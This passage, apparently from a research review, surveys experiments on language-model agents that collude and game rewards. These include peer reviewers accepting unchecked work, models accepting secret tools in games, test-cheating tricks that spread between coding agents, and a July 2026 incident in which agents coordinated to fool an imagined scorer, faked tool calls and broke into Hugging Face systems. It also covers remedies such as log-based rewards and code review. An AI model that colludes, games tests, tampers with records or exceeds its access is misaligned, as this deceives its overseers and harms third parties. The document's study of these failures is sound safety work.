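This is a prisoner's dilemma in which rejecting counts as defecting. The fine would have had to exceed 14.8 to remove the joint gain from accepting. The pairs that kept accepting despite the fine may therefore have been following a habit or responding to a payoff that still favoured accepting together.

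That explanation doesn't apply once the reward has stopped. Cahyono's evidence suggests that memory then keeps the collusion going. Deleting only the private notes left collusion at 66, 100 and 90 percent for the three models, so most pairs didn't need the notes by then, though they may have needed them at the start. Deleting the past messages ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna, cut it to 45 percent for Gemini and made no difference for DeepSeek. In a small follow-up, five GPT-6-Luna pairs could remember only their last five episodes. Their collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and none occurred in the sixth to tenth episodes after the reward stopped. When pairs could remember only two episodes, collusion stopped immediately.

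The persistence is less surprising given that the agents' records still contained feedback marking acceptance as the right verdict, and the end of payments did not contradict it. However, the agents had also read that the rule was unchanged.

These results may not hold for all colluding pairs, because Cahyono selected pairs that had started to collude within ten rewarded episodes, and slower pairs might have stopped colluding more easily. The results also varied with the type of task. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs worked on database searches, they accepted each other's work in 12 of 25 episodes after a silent stop but in only one of 25 after the notice.

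Single agents, like pairs, can keep cheating once they have started. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a preprint, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had single agents play ten consecutive games of the word-guessing puzzle Wordle, with the answer hidden in a file they could find. Three of the five models read the file in at least some runs. They often took several games to discover it, but after reading it once they almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", although knowing where the answer is would be enough to explain it.

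### Replacing one agent or both

An operator who finds that two agents are approving each other's work might replace one of them. Cahyono simulated this by wiping one agent's memory, so that a new agent took over under the same name.

With the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted work without the log, so there were no more collusive episodes. But the agent that kept its memory still accepted such work in 73 percent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent for DeepSeek and 56 percent for Gemini. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner was new made no difference. When Cahyono replaced both agents, the new pair never broke the rule together.

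Collusion usually came back when the reward was still in place. The table shows how often a pair accepted each other's work in two more episodes within five episodes of the replacement.

| Model | One agent replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 runs |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 runs |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 runs | 4 of 15 runs |

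For GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, keeping one experienced agent made collusion return sooner. The experienced agent may not have taught the newcomer to break the rule, because a pair counts as colluding as soon as both agents accept, and with one already accepting, only the other has to change. Gemini was the only model whose newcomers accepted clearly more often than agents in entirely fresh pairs, at 49 percent compared with 22 percent. Choosing a newcomer from a different model did not prevent collusion, which returned in 69 of 90 such runs.

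### The objection that the rule was impossible

Cahyono calls the start of the agents' behaviour a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody could follow, and treats only its persistence as the problem. A human reviewer who could approve work only after reading a file that the office email system always blocked would also soon start to use their own judgement.

Several results support this view. When Cahyono removed the message limit and gave complete logs of work with planted faults to agents that had been colluding, they accepted the faulty work in only two of 135 cases. In a further test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked agents whether the complete log had arrived. The colluding agents had broken the rule, but they told the truth in all 60 answers, even though answering "no" took 10 points from their partner.

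Single agents also break fewer rules when they have a legitimate alternative. *ImpossibleBench*, a preprint by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of one set, but on 9 percent when it could flag the task for a human and stop. The same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. In the peer-verification game, agents can only answer "accept" or "reject". Adding a third verdict, such as "I could not check this", would test the objection directly, provided that agents didn't lose reward by choosing it.

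The best reply is that the agents could have followed the rule by rejecting every time, as fresh agents did. They could not have done so and also earned a high reward, but their instructions were to maximise reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so the rule took priority. The office analogy also leaves out the purpose of the review, which was to catch faulty work, and the agents approved most of it.

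The behaviour also occurs when the rule is easier to satisfy. Luo and colleagues ran a version of the game with enough room to send the log. Reviewers received a complete log for 100 of 200 verdicts, and untrained agents accepted the work in 95 of the other 100. This count is somewhat strict, because a change in formatting was enough to make a log count as incomplete. With a check that ignored formatting, the agents still accepted the work in about 70 of the 74 cases without a complete log. Some of those logs may have been nearly complete, but the reviewers could have rejected the work and asked for the rest in the next episode.

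This reply shows that the agents were gaming their reward. It is less clear whether they were colluding, because an agent gains from accepting regardless of what its partner does. Cahyono's experienced agents kept accepting alongside newcomers who refused. By contrast, a unit that farms enemy shields gets nothing if its teammates keep shooting. Rose and colleagues also argue that agents collude only if they communicate, explicitly or implicitly, and are otherwise coordinating or cooperating.

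The team reward does make each agent's reward depend on its partner. Replacing one partner with a rule-follower would cut the other's average reward from 17.4 to 10, because it would lose most of the reward that came from the partner's verdict. Mutual acceptance is therefore a joint exploit, but a weak one, since each agent has enough reason to accept the other's work even if the other doesn't reciprocate. A minority of pairs openly agreed to accept each other's work, and these are the clearest cases of collusion.

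### Rewarding the evidence instead of the outcome

Luo and colleagues' remedy, PROVE, trains agents with a reward that depends on whether the complete log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

An agent that hasn't received the log always does better by rejecting the work than by accepting it, however often the other agent is right, so the penalty doesn't have to grow as agents improve. An agent that rejects everything can't do well, because it misses the +1 for accepting correct work that it has checked. To decide whether the log arrived, a simple program cuts it into 50-character pieces and looks for at least 99 percent of them in the messages.

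PROVE also divides up the credit. In a game with hundreds of steps, a single score for the whole run would be a poor guide. If three runs each contained one improper acceptance and a fourth contained two, the first three would score above average, and training would reinforce everything in them, including the improper acceptances. Luo and colleagues therefore compare each step with the same step in other runs of the same tasks, and reward it according to what it affects:

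- A verdict receives its own reward from the table.
- A message receives the average reward of the two verdicts, since it affects what both agents can check.
- A private note receives the reward of the agent's next verdict.
- Work on the agent's own task receives +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

The team trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes, changing only a small set of weights added to the model. The agents still saw the original reward and its misleading feedback, both in training and afterwards. On ten held-out task sequences, each run for the full ten episodes, the share of collusive episodes fell from 65.0 to 1.0 percent. Acceptances without the log fell from 72.5 to 5.5 percent of verdicts, so the improvement did not come from just one agent in each pair refusing to collude. The agents solved 86.5 percent of their tasks, compared with 87.0 percent before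 training, a difference within the noise.

After four rounds of training, a version without a reward for the task work solved 80.8 percent of tasks and colluded in 25.0 percent of episodes, while the full method solved 86.7 percent and colluded in 8.3 percent. The same weights do the work and the reviewing, so training only on reviewing can make the model worse at the work.

The trained agents also rarely accepted work without the log when paired with an untrained partner, doing so in 8.5 percent of verdicts. They still sometimes wrote notes that loosened the rule, but only 9 percent of those notes were followed by an acceptance in the next episode, compared with 72 percent before training. In the one remaining collusive episode, an agent had considered in a note whether to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine".

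The method worked less well when there was room to send the log. By the strict check, 83 of 200 verdicts lacked a complete log, and the trained agents still accepted in 66 of those cases. Luo and colleagues report that the agents had received a complete log in a different format in 24 of the 66 cases, and at least 90 percent of a log in another 18. In the other 24, they accepted with less than 90 percent of the log. The agents may have learned to refuse when the log cannot be sent without fully learning to insist on it when it can.

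Luo and colleagues tested the method in only one game, with pairs of agents. The trained behaviour persisted when the rule was reworded and when the message limit was made shorter or longer, but nobody has shown that it carries over to a different rule. Training also required the correct answer to every task and a rule that a program could check. A program can check a rule that code must pass its tests before approval, but not a rule that an argument must be convincing. The agents must also be unable to tamper with the check, which is not guaranteed in practice, since agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident faked tool calls in their own records.

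## Experiments on secret alliances and on exploits that spread between agents

The agents in the peer-verification game came to accept each other's work because their rewards favoured it. In some other experiments, researchers offer agents a tool for colluding and see whether they accept it. In others, researchers place an agent that already games its tests among agents that don't, and see whether those agents copy it.

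### The offer of a secret alliance

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) used two four-player games in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. In one, the card game Liar's Bar, a player puts down one to three cards and claims that they match the round's target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of an imaginary revolver with one bullet in six chambers. Players score points for surviving, for catching bluffs and for emptying their hands unchallenged.

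In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they pick. Apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river helps everybody but earns no points directly. Agents can also "zap" a neighbour, which freezes it for five steps.

The researchers offered agents either a private message channel with one other player or secret hints for the two of them. In Liar's Bar, the pair received hints not to challenge each other. An agent that accepted the offer chose a partner. The alliance formed only if the partner also accepted, and either agent could refuse without losing anything.

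Although the offer described the tool as unfair to the other players, ten of 12 models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. Both often accepted, however, when the offer still called the tool private and exclusive but no longer called it unfair. The researchers found a similar pattern in four newer models:

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
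|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools at most 37 percent of the time under neutral wording, so they were not simply agreeing to anything worded neutrally.

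One model's refusal can also stop another from colluding. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 percent of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3 percent of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz later asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a tool. When an observer could see the answer but not the record, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting a secret tool, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Claude Sonnet 5 often denied accepting fair tools too, so its denials may have little to do with collusion. But in Cahyono's peer-verification test, colluding agents always told an auditor the truth.

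### What the alliances did to the other players

The researchers studied actual play only with four small open models, so the results don't show how the larger models would have used the tools. In Liar's Bar, allies with the private channel challenged on 31 percent of occasions, down from 98 percent. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game, while the other players' average fell from 3.9 in games without tools to 3.1. About 74 percent of the allies' messages contained a promise not to challenge, and about 80 percent revealed cards.

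For Cleanup, the researchers measured how evenly the players shared the rewards:

E = 1 − Σ|Wᵢ − Wⱼ| / (2n ΣWᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is player i's cumulative score, n is the number of players, and the sum in the numerator covers every ordered pair of players. Equal scores give E = 1. If two of the four players split the total score equally and the other two get nothing, E = 0.5.

| Tool | Allies' average score per game, before and after | Other players' average, before and after | Final equality |
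|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.94 |
| Private channel | 6.79 → 5.87 | 5.54 → 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Secret hints | 6.35 → 6.61 | 6.19 → 0.06 | 0.79 |

The other players' scores per game collapsed with both the channel and the hints. Equality fell less with the hints, but they became available at game 10 of 20 and the channel at game 5, so the final scores with the hints include more games from before the alliance.

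The allies' scores hardly changed. They didn't take the apples the others would have picked, and the four players' combined score fell by about half. The players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning and zapping, possibly because the allies kept them frozen for much of the game.

### Unfair winning and reward gaming

Winning unfairly means getting ahead at other players' expense in a way the contest is not meant to allow. An agent can do this without gaming the scoring rule, and gaming the rule does not always harm anyone else.

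The Cleanup alliances are mainly examples of winning unfairly rather than gaming the reward, because the rules and rewards stayed the same and the allies could still score only by picking apples. Liar's Bar comes closer to reward gaming. The points for emptying a hand unchallenged are presumably meant to reward convincing play, but an ally could earn them when the next player had promised not to challenge. The offer presented the tools as coming from the game's designer, so it is debatable whether using them was cheating, as it was with Southampton's tournament entry.

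Zeng and Rudzicz took their definitions of collusion from Foxabbott and colleagues. Under the weak definition, at least two colluders each do better than they would have without colluding, and one or more victims each do worse. The strong definition also requires both the collusive and the ordinary policies to be Nash equilibria. Zeng and Rudzicz tested only for weak collusion, because language models don't necessarily play equilibrium strategies.

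The weak definition is broad enough to cover two agents that separately learned to play better at a third's expense. It is unclear whether the Cleanup alliances met it, since neither tool significantly raised the allies' average score per game. The researchers instead point to the allies' cumulative scores, which rose above those of the same players in games without tools.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) describes nearly the opposite case. Language models wrote programs to play a ten-player version of Cleanup. The programs could read the game's state to plan their moves, but nothing stopped them from changing it as well. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it wrote programs that altered the game in several ways. One player then used such a program while the other nine played normally.

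The most profitable policy raised the cheating player's reward from 17 to 1,000 (59 times as much) against nine players that only collected apples, and from 104 to 1,000 (9.6 times as much) against nine stronger players. The cheating player needed no help, so this was not collusion.

Some of these alterations made apples more plentiful for everyone. Gallego's efficiency figure for one alteration implies that the nine other players earned about 555 points each, compared with about 10 when all ten only collected apples. Gaming the scoring rule in this way helped the other players, unlike the secret alliances, which ruined the others' scores without tampering with the rule. A designer who watched only for harm to other players would have missed the altered game. Letting the programs read the game's state but not change it would have prevented the exploit.

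### How an exploit spreads between coding agents

Gallego's exploit did not spread beyond the player that used it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents pick up exploits from one another. They first created two "source" agents that cheated on programming tests. To do this, they trained models on invented documents about the testing environment and then rewarded them for passing tests that a program could fool. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly learned to change how the results were reported, and Gemma-3-12B mostly learned to end the test run early with a false signal of success.

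The researchers then gave 14 "target" models three to ten passing programs that a source agent had written for other tasks. Nobody trained or told the targets to cheat. A program counted as a confirmed hack if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check. The table shows how often some of the targets produced one.

| Target | Qwen source, 3 examples | Qwen source, 10 examples | Gemma source, 10 examples |
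|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues think the Qwen agent's trick spread more easily because it came in a file that looked like an ordinary part of the test setup, while ending a program abruptly looks less like part of a solution. Source agents that had received only the documents or only the reward training caused almost no cheating in the targets.

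Most of the smaller open models rarely copied either trick, perhaps because they didn't recognise it or couldn't reproduce it. That explanation is unlikely for GPT-5.5, which is highly capable. But even GPT-5.5 copied the exploit more often after its first attempt failed and it saw the error report, an increase that a test of first attempts alone would have missed. After such failures, it cheated in 14.5 percent of cases with three examples from the Qwen agent and 24.9 percent with ten.

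The exploit also spread through a shared memory, where the source and target recorded their programs and test results for the target to consult later. This route worked best on Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents could also pass on what they had learned through messages.

The exploit could spread even through plans written in ordinary language. Llama-3.3-70B produced a confirmed hack on 40.9 percent of problems when the Qwen source agent wrote the plans and revised them after each attempt, and on none when the plans came from a model that had not learned to cheat.

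This is imitation rather than collusion in the sense used here. Once a target has copied the trick, it can fool the tests by itself, even if the source is replaced. Copying could still help agents collude, because one agent can learn an exploit from another instead of discovering it independently.

A flawed test can also give cheating agents more influence. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating agent assign tasks to one of four coders based on their test records and other information. Several coordinators chose the cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same model. In a team that shares its code, the other coders would then see more of the exploit.

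### When an exploit grows or dies out

The researchers built chains of agents to test whether an exploit could persist without its source. Each agent learned from passing programs written by the agent before it, and only the first agent saw the source's programs.

Suppose that a small fraction x of the passing programs contain the exploit. An agent that sees k of them has a chance of about kx of seeing one that does. If it then cheats successfully with probability θ, hacks make up about kxθ of its attempts. If it also solves a fraction u of its tasks honestly, the fraction of hacks among its passing programs is about kxθ/u. The exploit therefore grows or shrinks at each step by a factor of

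R = kθ/u

The exploit spreads from a small start if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With five examples and an honest success rate of 90 percent, it spreads only if one hacked example makes the agent cheat more than 18 percent of the time. If the agent honestly solves only half its tasks, that threshold falls to 10 percent. Hard tasks help the exploit spread because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it.

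The experiments broadly fit this. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally reduced the share of hacks. On tasks that a model could solve honestly no more than half the time, cheating continued in several chains after the source of the hacks was gone. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains, the Gemma agent's trick became more common, and the code comments defending it became more frequent and more persuasive.

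The formula treats θ as fixed, but more persuasive comments probably made the agents more willing to cheat. The chains also carried forward only programs that passed the flawed tests. An exploit could therefore become easier to spread as it moved down a chain, and an estimate of R from the first few steps could be too low.

### What code review catches

Hu and colleagues also tested code review with the Qwen source agent as the planner. Asking coders to check whether their own programs really solved the problem reduced cheating in every model tested, but most models still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewers blocked most of the hacks. When the planner and coder received the reviewers' objections and tried again, several reviewers let through no hacks or almost none.

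The reviewers, even the strictest, also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that a program had passed the flawed tests. A reviewer that sees this result may rely on it even though the coder has gamed the tests, so it makes sense to withhold it.

These reviewers did better than the agents in the peer-verification game, but they were in an easier position because they could read the program itself and did not earn a shared reward for accepting it.

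### What prompted experiments can show

In all these experiments, researchers set up part of the behaviour. Gallego asked for exploits, Zeng and Rudzicz offered a tool for colluding, and Hu and colleagues trained agents to cheat. The results can show what agents are able to do, how much harm it causes and which defences work, but not how often agents would do the same if nobody had set it up.

The researchers supplied the first step in both sets of experiments. In the coding experiments, the targets copied the exploit without being instructed to, so the rates are evidence of what happens after exposure, but not of how often a team would contain a cheating agent to begin with. The secret-alliance experiments show that many models accept an offer to collude, but an agent that accepts might never have looked for a tool for colluding. Wording and instructions also affect the results. GPT-4.1's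 acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 100 to 14 percent when the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points.

Gallego found no reward hacking in the ordinary runs, which suggests that the request caused the hacking. But those runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the request went to Claude Opus 4.6, so the choice of model may also have mattered.

*Colosseum* compares prompted and unprompted behaviour more directly. Its agents cooperate on tasks such as scheduling hospital patients or dividing up software work. The researchers gave two agents a secret channel, then either gave them ordinary instructions or told them to maximise their joint reward. An agent's regret is the reward it missed by not choosing its best action, given what the others did. The researchers measured the pair's advantage, which is the other agents' average regret minus the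 pair's own. A language model also judged the pair's messages for signs of collusion.

| Change compared with no secret channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage increased | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 on a scale of 0 to 5 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

An increase in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence of unprompted collusion. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move in either direction, at least 11 would show an increase about a third of the time, while at least 15 would do so only about 1 percent of the time.

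The two agents may also have coordinated better because they could exchange more messages. In one message that *Colosseum* presents as unprompted collusion, an agent says which task it will take and suggests avoiding duplicated work, which sounds like ordinary teamwork. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of secrecy and extra communication. Giving the pair an additional public channel would help separate the two effects.

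Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then mostly acted as the team wanted, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". An auditor who read only the messages would have overestimated the harm, but without them would have missed the attempt. Colluding pairs gained less of an advantage when told to deceive and manipulate than when simply told to maximise their joint reward. Tests that use strongly worded prompts may therefore underestimate what a colluding pair could achieve.

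### Teams that behave worse than a single agent

A team of agents can behave worse than a single agent even when its members have no secret channel and none was trained to cheat. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The ten business consulting tasks and two software tasks all involved a tension between the business goal and ethical behaviour. In one, a news recommendation system could attract more views by promoting misinformation.

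With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters compared 74 consulting proposals and gave those from teams an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, versus 0.72 for those from single agents. Single agents refused tasks more often, but that explained only about 22 percent of the gap on the researchers' automated ethics scale.

The researchers attribute the gap to how the teams divided the work. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics, whereas a single agent saw the whole problem. Some agents raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and stopped including them in emails. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's strategy that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced system.

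This resembles mutual acceptance of work, but the researchers found no agreement to cheat, and the agents earned no reward for approving bad proposals, so it is better described as a failure of coordination than as collusion. Leaving objectors out of the emails still had much the same effect as a secret alliance would have, because it excluded the agents most likely to stop the plan.

The finding does not hold for every model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap between single agents and teams. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on a medical software task. On the news task, Claude Opus 4.5 behaved better than its predecessor both alone and in teams, but the gap stayed at 0.14.

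## The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

Unlike the consulting agents, which knew they belonged to a team, the agents in a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 each had their own task and grade, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them made contact with each other anyway and worked together for days on ways to fool the test's scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

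On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical account of the incident and its causes. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

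The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a program through a specific vulnerability and bring back a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Nearly all the rest ran on the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

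The agents used a shared software service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. From 11 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private data, until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible to complete as intended. The test's developers estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of tasks, the specified vulnerability does not allow a break-in. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, or 22 percent, for which none of its models had ever produced the right answer. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its version of the test accepted a correct flag however the agent obtained it, so an agent could sometimes pass an "impossible" task by exploiting a different vulnerability.

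Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. This may be partly because an agent that can't solve its task keeps working for longer. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the board.

An agent that cannot pass honestly has little to lose by looking for a way to cheat. Similarly, the StarCraft teams with little chance of winning had the most to gain from letting enemy shields regrow.

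### A check that did not exist

Within hours of finding one another, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a language model would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified vulnerability. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check.

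The agents therefore spent days trying to fool a scorer that existed only in their reasoning. They looked for ways to swap their target programs for easier ones, falsify the record of their actions and interfere with the grading. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, because they expected the scorer to find the flag in its transcript and disqualify the agent. At least 96 of the transcripts contain tool calls that agents faked, although all the fakes the investigators found were small tests. By 13 July the agents had found no general way past the imagined scorer.

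The incident is good evidence that agents tried to game a reward together, but much weaker evidence that this raised any agent's grade. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the test shut them down, and the investigators did not closely examine what agents submitted at the end.

Once an agent knew how to calculate its flag, it could have cheated alone, just as a coding agent that has copied a trick no longer needs the agent it copied. The experiments on the scorer were collusion in the full sense because they depended on a group. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't learn anything from the grading that follows. Some agents left scripts behind that would report to the message board when the scorer ran, which was useful only if other agents were there to read the report.

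Luo and colleagues see agents working together against a check on them in both the incident and their own peer-verification game. In both cases, the agents also could not earn their reward without breaking a rule. But the agents in the game shared a reward and checked each other, whereas the ExploitGym agents were graded separately and tried to fool an outside scorer.

### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues agree that many were looking for solutions, but think that learning to trick the scorer mattered more. They had a language model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

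| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting a target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

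The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The two leading reasons also overlap, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts to see how the scorer had graded them.

This difference helps explain why the agents cooperated. A stolen solution helps only agents with that task, whereas a way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. Hundreds of agents therefore had a common interest in finding one.

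### How agents with separate grades became a group

ExploitGym did not rank the agents against each other, so one agent's pass did not hurt the others' results. Agents therefore lost little by sharing a discovery and could benefit from reading other agents' discoveries. That alone would have produced a busy message board, but it would also have given agents a reason to read everything and contribute little. Wijk and colleagues looked for such free-riding and did not notice any. They also found few explicit trades, in which one agent helped another only in return for help.

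The agents soon divided up the work. Roughly ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent began giving jobs to other agents, some of which went on to recruit more. While the new agent was active, it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it.

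Agents also adopted conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. Before replacing an absent agent's file, one agent looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence and announced a countdown. It went ahead when no other agent objected. The conventions didn't always work. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and several agents ignored requests to wait. The investigators used a language model to find many of these episodes, and they warn that it may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

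The attack on Hugging Face shows how agents adopted one another's goals. The board's founder had suggested looking for credentials, and another agent took up the search and later found a first way in. Hundreds of agents then dropped what they were doing. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already on the board joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. Only a quarter of the agents in the sample of 100 gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining, so most seem to have adopted the goal because they thought it might help with their own.

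Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Some agents came to treat the board as the authority to consult, and agents occasionally used it to hold each other back. When one agent asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent complied. But the transcripts contain only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one.

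### What training had rewarded

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that could keep working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own goals. It also found that training had rewarded several of the behaviors involved.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, which its interface had no way to do. It gave itself extra permissions, changed the time and also earned the reward. OpenAI reports that cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that probing of the surrounding infrastructure increased in one of them.

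Agents had also learned to contact one another. In May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note requesting it where other agents might look. Others found such notes and began to add their own. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes the improvised contact began as a generalisation from that training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

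Training could have encouraged agents to help each other even if each had a separate reward. Suppose an agent posts a question, answers another agent's question while it waits, then receives the answer it needs and passes. Unless the training procedure identifies which steps mattered, it reinforces the whole run, including the help the agent gave. This is the credit-assignment problem that also arises in teams with a shared reward. It could explain why agents share information, but it does less to explain why an agent would ruin its own chances, because a failed run earns no reward and so isn't reinforced.

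The agents' instructions also mattered. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in its public products.

### Agents that gave up their own score

Some of the agents' experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them. Leaving a script to watch the scorer risked disrupting the grading. Some agents tried to shut down their own target program to see whether an easier one would replace it. If the target did not come back, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. One agent volunteered to try to force a reset of its own environment and never reported back. The others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned against repeating the test.

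These agents made sacrifices without anyone at OpenAI asking them to, whereas people had written sacrifice into the programs in Southampton's tournament entry.

Much of the sacrifice was cheaper than it sounds. Suppose an agent thinks it has a probability q of passing, and that giving up its own attempt would increase the expected number of other agents that pass by G. If it gives each of the others' passes a weight w compared with its own, it should make the sacrifice when

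wG > q

which resembles the sharing-weight condition in the respawn example. An agent that puts its own chance at 2 percent, and expects to give 300 others an extra 1 percent each, has q = 0.02 and G = 3. It should volunteer if w is more than about 0.007. If its own chance were 50 percent, w would have to be more than about 0.17.

Recruiters made use of this by looking for agents that had little budget left, and by telling one reluctant agent that it was already poisoned and so would lose no scoring value. Another agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It hesitated, then reasoned that its "own utility" might already be near zero and agreed. If the agents were wrong about the transcript check, as they seem to have been, poisoned agents were giving up a pass they could have had immediately.

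An agent with no chance of passing would gain nothing by helping other agents, so it would need some other reason to help. This leaves open why such agents came to value other agents' success, or to act as if they did.

### Learned group reward or obedience

The blog Planned Obsolescence published one investigator's personal view of the incident. A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This explains the cheating and much of the sharing well, but not why an agent would damage its own chances to help other agents.

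One possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained the research model with a shared reward. Suppose five agents each submit an answer in training, and each receives one point for every correct answer in the group. If three are right, all five get three points. When the tasks are easy, each agent earns the most by solving its own, but when they are hard, the group can score higher if one agent fails its task while finding out something that helps the other four. Training would then reinforce this behavior, and agents might repeat it in a test where they no longer share a reward.

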